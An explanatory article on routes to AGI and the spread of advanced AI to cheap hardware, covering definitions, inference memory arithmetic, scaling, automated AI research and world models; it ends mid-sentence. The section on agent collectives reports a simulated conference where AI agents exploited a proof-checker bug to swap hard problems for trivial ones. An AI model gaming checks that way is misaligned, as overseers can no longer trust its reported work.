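# Routes to artificial general intelligence and the spread of advanced AI to cheaper hardware

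## What AGI means and what it takes to run a model

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are large language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and other data and then produce text or computer code one small piece at a time. The strongest, called frontier models, run in data centres on specialised chips. These chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Weaker models can run on a gaming computer. Forecasters want to know whether and when frontier models will amount to AGI, and how long it will be before a gaming computer can run models with the same abilities.

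### What counts as AGI

Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI have claimed that AGI already exists, but in September 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called that premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Much of this dispute is probably about definitions, which differ in which humans the machine has to match and on what tasks. Some also limit what it may cost to run.

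Legg sets a fairly low bar for "minimal AGI", which The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. His next level, "full AGI", covers everything human minds have achieved, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and artificial superintelligence goes beyond that. These levels are hard to test for because nobody can list everything people can do. In Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg suggests assembling a broad range of tests and, once a system reaches human level on all of them, letting people try hard to find a cognitive task where it still falls short. If they can't, he would consider it an AGI for practical purposes.

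*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg, likewise defines AGI as AI at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. It adds that the first AGI will be superhuman at many things, since current models already are. By this definition, the date AGI arrives depends on when AI's weakest abilities reach that level.

Demis Hassabis, another founder of the same laboratory, defines AGI as something much harder to reach. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes his definition from January 2026: a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, "and I mean all". Hassabis's examples were a new theory of physics on the scale of general relativity and a new genre of art, and he then added the physical skill of elite athletes. Mint's October profile, *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about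 to change radically*, gives a shorter definition, the full cognitive range of the human brain. Hassabis has also proposed testing whether a system given only what physicists knew before one of Einstein's discoveries can make that discovery. Reports disagree about which discovery. In Kanchwala (2026), *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, the system gets knowledge up to 1911 and has to produce general relativity, while in Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) it gets knowledge up to 1901 and has to produce the discoveries of 1905.

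Athletes aside, Hassabis's definition of AGI is close to Legg's full AGI, which Legg expects three to six years after minimal AGI. The two founders could therefore give dates for AGI that are years apart even if they agreed completely about the technology.

A survey needs something more concrete. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) ties AGI to the labour market. The institute, which polls AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, asked about a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

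- It can outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation.
- Running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

The word "every" makes this definition strict, since AGI has not been reached if even one desk job can't be automated. A footnote in the same publication defines the milestone differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That sets a higher standard of skill but leaves out cost. The panel forecasts when more than half of its members will agree that the system exists, not when the system will arrive, so the answer depends partly on how quickly experts come to agree.

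The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, mostly avoids the term AGI because people use it so differently. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a series of narrower milestones instead. The closest to what people usually mean by AGI is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To make that checkable, the group imagines placing the system in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The system would then have to be able to fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States. It would not have to automate them all at once, but it would have to be able to automate any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing.

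The group's Automated Coder is a much smaller milestone than AGI. The 2025 definition requires AI coders, working alone with 5% of an AI company's computing power, to be as productive as the company's human coders would be without any AI. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project defined it more simply as the point when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The milestone matters to forecasters because coding is a large part of AI research, so automating it could bring later milestones closer.

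The blog Planned Obsolescence argues that changing the definition of AGI can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics that shows a far wider gap between two milestones that sound almost the same. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation.

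Definitions of AGI differ on whether cost matters. Hassabis and Legg define AGI by ability alone, so a system that needed a whole data centre to do one accountant's work could qualify. It would not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition until it became cheaper to run.

### Training, inference and memory

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers it learns in training. During training, a program feeds the model data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Engineers count this work in FLOP, arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication, and measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Inference is the computation needed to run the trained model. A developer pays for training once per model, but every use adds an inference cost. No one trains a frontier model on a home computer, and the first obstacle to running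 one there is usually memory.

To run at a useful speed, a model's parameters should fit in the memory attached to the chip. How much room they take is simple arithmetic:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 32 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits (2 bytes), needs 64 GB of memory to hold them. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the top gaming card of its generation, has 32 GB. Quantisation, or storing each parameter in fewer bits, shrinks the same model to 16 GB at 4 bits per parameter, usually with some loss of quality.

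| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| 744 billion | 1,488 GB | 744 GB | 372 GB |

At 8 bits, the 32-billion-parameter model would fill the card's memory exactly, so in practice it does not fit. The chip also needs memory for intermediate results and for the text in progress, as the online notes *Ch 4 — Memory* explain. At 4 bits, half the card's memory stays free for these. That probably helps explain why so many models on Epoch AI's list of those that run on a single gaming card have 32 or 33 billion parameters.

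Memory has to be fast as well as large enough to hold the model. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* defines memory bandwidth as the maximum rate at which data can move between a chip's memory and the units that do the arithmetic. A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. For each new token, a standard model reads every parameter from memory and does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about 64 billion FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter model.

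Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, performs about 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and reads 3,350 GB per second from memory, according to *Ch 4 — Memory*. Its arithmetic units could handle over 15,000 tokens a second, but its memory can deliver those 64 GB of parameters only about 52 times a second. With one user waiting for one answer, the chip therefore produces at most 52 tokens a second, and its arithmetic units sit idle nearly all the time. A data centre avoids much of this idle time by serving many users together, so that one reading of the parameters yields a token for each of them, but someone at home has no other users to share with.

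Chip comparisons that count only FLOP/s can therefore mislead. Epoch AI notes that bandwidth often limits inference, and in November 2026 it published an index that rates inference hardware by memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

For models that fit in its memory, the gaming card offers high bandwidth for its price. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists the RTX 5090 with up to 1.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth and a price of $2,000, against more than $25,000 for an H100. That is over half the H100's bandwidth for less than a tenth of the price. The card has to read the 4-bit model's 16 GB for each token, so it can generate at most about 110 tokens a second, which is much faster than anyone reads.

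Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes them faster but no smaller. GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active at a time, according to a talk at the AI Engineer conference (2026). At 4 bits per parameter, the chip reads about 20 GB per token, close to the 32-billion-parameter case. But the machine still has to hold all 372 GB, and the speaker suggests using a high-end workstation or a server with eight professional graphics cards.

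### Open-weight and closed models

GLM 5.2 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights (another word for parameters) and, with suitable hardware, run, modify and keep the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own servers and sells access, so it can change the price, block a user or withdraw the model. A developer has no such control over a copy that someone has already downloaded.

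Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks how far downloadable models trail closed ones. The gap between closed models and those that run on a gaming card is a separate matter. For example, anyone can download GLM 5.2, but it is too big for nearly everyone's computer, so a company or government can run it years before a hobbyist can.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Researchers need a common measure of ability to estimate how many months one model is behind another. Individual benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, work poorly for comparisons over several years. Early models score near zero on a hard benchmark and later ones score near 100%, and scores at either extreme don't distinguish better models from worse ones. Developers also report results on different benchmarks.

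The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, 41 in the version that Epoch AI's *Overview* describes. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare pupils who sat different exams. Suppose model A was tested on benchmarks 1 and 2, and model B on benchmarks 2 and 3. Benchmark 2 links the two models, and with enough such overlaps a statistical program can work out the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model together. A model ranks higher for doing well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if able models do badly on it, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains.

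Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a score from 20% to 80% therefore takes a gain of about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

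The program uses only benchmark scores, without release dates or training computation, so a steady rise in the ECI over time is a finding, not an assumption of the method. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. It puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 126 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at about 162 (90% range 159 to 166).

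The essay *General capability* compares the ECI's single score to IQ because the modelling assumptions determine the size of a point. A rise from 130 to 140 therefore need not be the same amount of improvement as one from 150 to 160. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* raises a problem that bears directly on AGI: some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty fits both. The ECI is therefore more reliable for comparing one model with another, which is all that measuring a lag requires, than for locating human level on its scale.

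### How the two questions connect

The rest of the subject consists of two questions. The first is by what route and when an AI system will first meet one of the definitions of AGI. The second is how long an open-weight model, or a model that runs on cheap hardware, takes to match a given level of performance after a frontier model reaches it.

Much the same forces drive progress toward AGI and the spread of advanced AI to cheaper hardware. Genewein and colleagues break the yearly growth of AI computing into three factors: chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on them, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold. Multiplied together and rounded down, these give roughly tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gains in algorithmic efficiency.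 If AGI needs some fixed amount of effective compute, that growth rate determines how soon the biggest spenders reach it.

Even without more spending, better chips and better algorithms cut the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year, according to a cautious estimate from the same source. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Anyone who expects fast algorithmic progress to bring AGI early should therefore usually expect AGI to spread quickly too, while someone who expects it to come mainly from enormous spending has less reason to. Genewein and colleagues caution that more advanced systems might need much more computation to run, and that if most useful work came to depend on those systems, cheap access to older abilities would matter less.

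## Theory: accounts in which today's methods lead to AGI

Researchers who expect AGI to come from large language models disagree about what will close the remaining gap. Some think more computation, data and practice will be enough. Others expect AI systems to take over AI research and find the missing improvements. A third idea is that many cooperating agents (AI systems that take actions such as running code or using a website) could together do what no single agent can. More than one of these could happen at once, but they differ in how much hardware the first AGI would need.

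Genewein and colleagues discuss all three, along with a change of basic method, as routes from AGI to superintelligence. They start from human-level AGI, so applying their arguments to the period before it requires some care, especially for cooperating agents, because each agent in their version is already an AGI.

### More computation, data and practice

Language models' prediction errors have fallen along a fairly smooth curve as developers have increased parameters, training data and computation together. The curve is roughly a power law, so each tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by about the same proportion. Each successive cut therefore takes ten times as much computation as the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a slope equivalent to about 15 ECI points for each tenfold increase; GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 are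 about 36 points apart. Steady progress thus depends on exponential growth in effective compute.

Genewein and colleagues' tenfold yearly growth in effective compute combines three factors (1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms). The hardware trend goes back six decades and is perhaps the least uncertain of the three. The algorithmic factor seems the most uncertain, because estimates of it differ so much. Those that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5 a year, for initial training at small scale, to 10 a year, for everything developers do to improve a model, though they partly measure different things. With the other two factors unchanged, five years of growth would multiply effective compute by about 5,600 under the lowest estimate and 74 million under the highest.

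Training needs data as well as computation, and good human-written text may run out later this decade. Developers increasingly have models learn by practice instead. A model attempts a programming task or a mathematics problem, a program checks the answer, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. According to Genewein and colleagues, the training that follows the initial text stage, much of it practice of this kind, has begun to use as much computation as that stage, or more.

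A model that trains naively on its own output tends to stagnate or get worse. But it can improve if it uses extra computation to search for better answers than its first attempt, and then trains on those. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman play at chess and Go this way. Board games have exact rules and a clear winner, which much office work lacks. Mathematics is closer to chess, and the method has achieved a great deal there. The AI results that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

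Another argument that today's methods could lead to AGI is theoretical. Marcus Hutter, one of the DeepMind report's co-authors, defined an ideal agent called AIXI. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives simpler explanations more weight, and plans the actions with the highest expected reward. No other agent scores better on average across all computable tasks, if simpler tasks count for more. No computer can run AIXI, but a language model trained to predict a huge variety of text is arguably a rough approximation of the part of AIXI that makes predictions, and the software that lets the model plan and act could supply the rest. However, a proof that unlimited computation would suffice gives little indication of what a data centre can do, and Genewein and colleagues call arguments of this kind neither complete nor conclusive.

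Few people now argue that scaling alone will lead to AGI. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that current methods fall short, because models still cannot reliably keep learning after training, handle very long tasks or make robust decisions in changing situations. The plausible version of the scaling account is that developers will fix these weaknesses by adding to current methods while computation keeps growing, without needing a different design such as one built around a model of the physical world.

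A harder objection is what Alexander Lerchner, another co-author, calls the abstraction barrier. The DeepMind report describes a hypothetical model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only the science known before Newton. According to the report, this model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. Today's models got those concepts from people. If the barrier is real, it would probably rule out AGI as Hassabis defines it, but perhaps not Legg's minimal AGI, because most people never invent a concept like gravitation either.

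The inputs could also stop growing. Investment cannot rise 2.5-fold a year for long unless AI earns enough to pay for it. If investment levelled off, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of roughly tenfold. Political opposition could have a similar effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

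The scaling account would be less likely to be right if each tenfold increase in effective compute brought a smaller gain in ability than the last, or if models kept improving at mathematics and coding but remained stalled at work that no program can check.

If the account is right, the first AGI will probably come from one of the largest training runs of its day. Suppose it needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best model, which the trend would reach in about three years. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they would contribute a factor of 27 over that time, and the developer would still need about 37 times as much physical computation. Running the finished model may not take 37 times the hardware, because Genewein and colleagues suggest that model sizes may grow more slowly than computation, since very large models make long chains of reasoning slow and expensive.

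### AI systems that do AI research

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. The mechanism is a feedback loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI on the same chips, and more capable AI finds the next improvements sooner. Forecasts such as the AI Futures Model depend heavily on this loop.

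Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in human researchers, training computation or other outside inputs. Automating AI research does not guarantee this, because each improvement uses up an idea and the next is usually harder to find. Whether acceleration sustains itself depends on the return to research, r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles.

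Take a company whose research is entirely automated and whose stock of chips is fixed. Twice the efficiency lets it run twice as many AI researchers, so

research done per month ∝ efficiency ∝ (total research so far)^r

Suppose the first doubling of total research takes 12 months. If r is 1.3, efficiency rises over that time by a factor of 2^1.3, or about 2.5. The next doubling requires twice as much research, but the workforce is 2.5 times as productive, so it takes about 10 months. If r is 0.7, the workforce is 1.6 times as productive, and the next doubling takes about 15 months.

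| Return to research (r) | Months for each of the first five doublings | Total months | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12, 15, 18, 22, 28 | 95 | 11-fold |
| 1.0 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 | 32-fold |
| 1.3 | 12, 10, 8, 6, 5 | 41 | 91-fold |

Growth is exponential when r is exactly 1, slower than exponential when r is below 1, and faster when r is above 1. With r at 1.3, doubling times shrink so quickly that the formula gives infinite efficiency in month 64. Since that is impossible, real growth would level off at some limit, but nobody knows how high that limit is.

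Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central values of 0.83 from computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 from computer vision, and 1.89 from language models. Tadepalli's own estimate, calculated by dividing the growth rate of efficiency at a fixed task by the growth rate of research staff, is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

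Tadepalli also argues that a return above 1 is not enough. If AI does nine-tenths of the tasks in AI research a million times faster, people still have to do the remaining tenth, and their speed limits progress. So the share of tasks that AI can do has to rise quickly as well.

No public list shows which research tasks AI has automated, so Tadepalli estimates the trend from time horizons. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software. Tadepalli estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling would automate about 60% of the research work left to people. The resulting capability return is 3.45, well above the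 break-even value of 1. The inference from test tasks to research work is somewhat doubtful, because the 96 tasks may not resemble the work of an AI laboratory.

When Tadepalli draws all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions hold in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading that as the probability of an explosion. The more useful findings are that efficiency is the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of draws, and that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. That rate also makes the growth accounting for effective compute so uncertain.

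Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that this would require each additional ECI point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, after a period in which Anthropic's models gained 16 points. That is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is an overestimate. But the gain per point seems to be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

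An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might get rapidly better at improving algorithms, where results are easy to test, without getting much better at law or management. A narrow acceleration would not be enough to reach AGI if the definition covers every desk job.

### Do ideas get too hard to find?

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that predictions of runaway self-improvement rest on growth assumptions that their defenders have not adequately supported. One such assumption, made by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that AI systems would become rapidly easier to improve as they grew more powerful. According to *Summary*, an online outline of the paper, Thorstad responds that fifty years of hardware improvements have brought diminishing gains in intelligence, so improvement has been getting harder.

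Economists have found something similar across many fields. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* describes a sharp fall in research productivity, which would seem to undercut forecasts of explosive growth. It also notes a reply from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that growth can still accelerate if returns diminish slowly enough. In the example above, where r is 1.3, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.7 times as much research as the one before, but the workforce has doubled by then, so growth accelerates.

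Thorstad is right that Good's "unquestionably" was unjustified, but his objection doesn't show whether r is above or below 1, and neither do the estimates. Automated researchers would also be much easier to multiply than human ones. Keeping chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues point out that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after little more than a year.

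### Experiments need computation

AI researchers also have to test their ideas, which usually means training trial models. If the number of chips is fixed, a million brilliant researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. I think this is the most serious objection to a software-only acceleration, and several of its critics agree.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, tries to put numbers on the problem. It borrows a standard economic model with two inputs, here computation and research labour. If labour cannot fully replace computation, progress has a top speed however many researchers there are. With equal weight on both inputs,

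maximum speed-up = 2^(−1/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that measures how well one input replaces the other. The closer it is to zero, the weaker the bottleneck. An estimate from American manufacturing, −0.4, gives a top speed of about six times today's pace. Estimates from across the economy give anything from 2 to 100 times.

The note's author doubts that figures from factories apply to AI research, because a more efficient algorithm lets a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips, while a factory worker has no comparable way to multiply machines. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of experiments that could be run at close to the size of the largest models has fallen for a decade. Algorithmic progress hasn't slowed accordingly, which counts against the objection that only experiments of that size are informative.

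*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether four AI companies shifted their spending toward computation as it became cheaper relative to staff between 2014 and 2024. In the basic model, they shifted strongly, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. A value above 1 means that labour and computation can largely replace each other. When the model accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the estimate fell to about zero, which means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

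So the same 27 data points support opposite conclusions. The most important data are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research computation was always a third of training computation. If that ratio changed over the years, both results could be wrong.

Better algorithms may depend on more computation. Cunningham and colleagues cite Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scale than at small scale. Some improvements pay off only in big training runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, AI researchers could keep finding algorithms that their company had too little computation to exploit.

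Training also takes time. In the example where r is 1.3, the eighth doubling takes less time than a three-month training run. More efficient algorithms would shorten the run needed for a given level of ability, and developers can improve the software around a model without retraining it. Neither helps much if each new generation needs a run as large as the company can manage.

Forethought's author estimates a 10–40% chance that, despite these bottlenecks, there will be a software explosion, meaning that effective training compute rises 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. At the recent rate of tenfold a year, that rise would take five years. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. The estimates are consistent, but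 they come from the same research group and rest largely on judgement.

The cleanest test would be to give research teams randomly assigned amounts of labour and computation and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but expect it to be expensive. If AI did a growing share of the research but efficiency improved no faster, that would be evidence against the self-improvement account.

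If software improvements alone can sustain the loop, the first AGI could run on chips installed before anyone knew how to build it. Its developer would still need a very large number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Other developers who learned the new algorithms could then need much less hardware to follow.

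If computation is the bottleneck, the owners of the most chips keep their advantage, and progress is limited by how quickly new chips arrive. AI could speed up their arrival too. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two further feedback loops, in which AI improves chip technology and chip production. Both involve factories and physical tests, so they would probably be slower than the software loop.

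### Many agents working together

Perhaps a large group of AI agents could reach general ability before any single model does, just as a company can build an airliner that none of its employees could build alone. Legg's test for AGI concerns what a system can do and doesn't require the system to be a single model.

Genewein and colleagues explain why AI groups might work better than human ones. A developer can copy a trained agent in moments, and the copies can share what they learn. A coordinating agent could read reports from every worker, so the group would need fewer layers of management. Alternatively, agents could trade services in a market and use prices to allocate the work. A group can also keep notes, tools and finished proofs for later agents to use, which might partly make up for a single model's inability to keep learning.

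Human organisations gain from both parallel work and specialisation. Today's AI groups gain mostly from parallel work, since their "specialists" are often the same model with different instructions. This is a problem for this account because, if AGI depends on AI's weakest abilities, a thousand copies with the same weakness are not much help. Tadepalli makes a related point about research, arguing that it is implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

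Long tasks add another difficulty, because errors accumulate. In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) consider an agent that has to find a supplier, compare prices, ask about changes, negotiate, pay and check the delivery. If the websites and services it uses respond correctly 90% of the time at each step, the whole task succeeds only 53% of the time, and at 80% it succeeds 26% of the time. The calculation assumes independent failures and no second attempts, so an agent that notices its mistakes should do better. Ding and Wang both work for Alibaba, which has a commercial interest in the reliable trading platforms they recommend.

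Groups of agents can also spread bad solutions. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others soon copied it. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Adding agents therefore helps only if something reliable checks their work, and practice on checkable tasks has the same limit.

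The collectives account would be less plausible if teams of agents did no better than a single agent given the same total computation, or did better only on work that splits neatly into independent parts. Researchers do not yet know how a group's ability grows with the number of agents.

A collective could run on modest machines, but it might need a lot of them. If each member were a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter, it would fit on one gaming card, and agents that exchange only text don't need the fast links between chips that a large training run needs. A thousand such agents doing one accountant's work could easily fail the Forecasting Research Institute's cost condition. If computing costs fell fourfold each year, though, a thousand agents would cost in five years about what one costs today. Someone with a single gaming card could already run the same agents in turn,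 roughly a thousand times more slowly.

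## Theory: accounts in which AGI needs a different design

Many researchers doubt that a large language model can be the core of the first AGI, though they disagree about what it lacks. Most AI companies would say that scaling works. Demis Hassabis is somewhere in between. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying that existing techniques might scale up to AGI with some innovation, and that there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. His definition of AGI is demanding, so someone with a lower bar could agree with him about the technology and still give a lower probability that big ideas are missing.

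A different design could also need very different hardware. The smooth curves relating computation to ability describe language models, and a new kind of system would have its own curve.

### World models

A world model is an internal representation of part of the world that predicts what will happen next, including the results of an action. For example, a waiter with a full tray can picture what will happen at a swing door, so he turns round and pushes it with his back. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models are a poor way to get this ability. Before leaving Meta in 2025, he said that scaling them up would not lead to human-level AI.

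LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of what comes next rather than every pixel. A system that generates video has to predict details such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree, which is nearly impossible and seldom matters. In a JEPA, one network turns the present scene into a summary, in the form of a list of numbers, and another does the same for what comes next. A third predicts the second list from the first, and training reduces the prediction error. The summaries can then leave out the leaves and keep the car that is about to pass behind the tree. Training also needs a safeguard against giving every scene the same summary, which would make the error small without capturing anything about the scene.

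To plan, an agent has to predict the results of its own actions. AMI Labs, LeCun's new company, has raised over $1 billion to build "action-conditioned" world models, which predict what will happen if an agent takes a given action in the present scene. An agent could try several plans inside the model and carry out the best one. Meta's V-JEPA 2 is some evidence that this works, since a robot using it moved objects it had never seen before on command. LeCun's supporters hope that similar systems will plan abstract projects, such as launching a product in a new market, by breaking them into smaller and smaller steps. Transformer reports that, for now, planning with world models works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

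World models probably won't make AGI cheap to build, at least at first. Oliver Cameron, whose company Odyssey makes them, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion. If world models have to grow in the same way, they will need big data centres too. Their training data are also harder to get than text, and startups already pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads. A JEPA should save some computation by not predicting pixels, but nobody knows how much it would save in an AGI system.

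### Whether language models form world models anyway

LeCun's criticism would be weaker if a system trained only to predict the next word developed a good world model. Researchers have tested this in worlds small enough that they know the correct model.

The best-known test comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which describes a small language model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model never saw a board or the rules, but it reliably produced legal moves, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). To find out how, the researchers trained probes, which are small separate programs that predict the position on the board from the numbers inside the model. Simple linear probes did badly, but more flexible ones succeeded.

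A probe might find information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers altered the model's internal numbers to represent a different board. In at least some situations, its moves changed to match. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later explained why the linear probes had failed. Those probes classified discs as black or white, while the model recorded each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes also worked when discs were labelled by player instead of colour, and adding a few numbers inside the model was enough to control its moves.

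An experiment with New York taxi rides seemed to show the opposite. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on turn-by-turn directions in Manhattan. The models gave a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. Route-finding also failed when the researchers forced the models to take detours.

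Valid next moves can be weak evidence of a good world model. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a seven-column version of Connect Four that continues until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 spaces high, a program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, will make a legal move in over 99% of positions because so few columns are full. The researchers therefore also tested longer continuations. Two routes that end at the same intersection should allow the same onward journeys, but the models often treated them differently.

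Two years later, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside one of these models. They could identify nearly every intersection from the model's internal activity. In one test, they inserted the signal for an intersection, gave the model a move, and measured which other intersections' signals grew most. The correct intersection ranked first for 77% of streets and in the top five for 93%. They also found a kind of compass that pointed toward the destination. When they disabled it, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

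The bad routes arose because the model misidentified its position on a good map. It stores 4,516 intersections as overlapping patterns, so it can confuse one with another when the signal for the correct one is weak. This happened mostly on long rides when the destination was still far away, a situation that was very rare in training. A typical training ride began 9 moves from its goal, compared with 32 in the test that had produced the strange map. Even in that test, only 8.5% of rides included an illegal move, and strengthening the correct signal removed much of the problem.

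The new analysis largely reverses the usual reading of the New York study. Prediction alone can produce an accurate world model, so the strong claim that language models can't represent the world is wrong. A weaker version of LeCun's criticism still holds, because an agent that gets lost in unfamiliar conditions is unreliable even if its map is good. Manhattan's street grid is also a very simple world, and researchers can't check a language model's representation of a kitchen or an office nearly as thoroughly.

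### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's research on reinforcement learning from 2013 to 2026, is more concerned with what AI systems learn from. Language models get most of their knowledge from human writing, while reinforcement learning systems try things and learn from the rewards. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 to build AI that learns entirely from experience, without imitating human data.

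Silver was a student of Richard Sutton, who with Andrew Barto described one of the field's main methods, temporal-difference learning, in the 1980s. The system keeps an estimate of how well things are likely to turn out from each situation, and corrects it when the next situation provides better information. In its simplest form,

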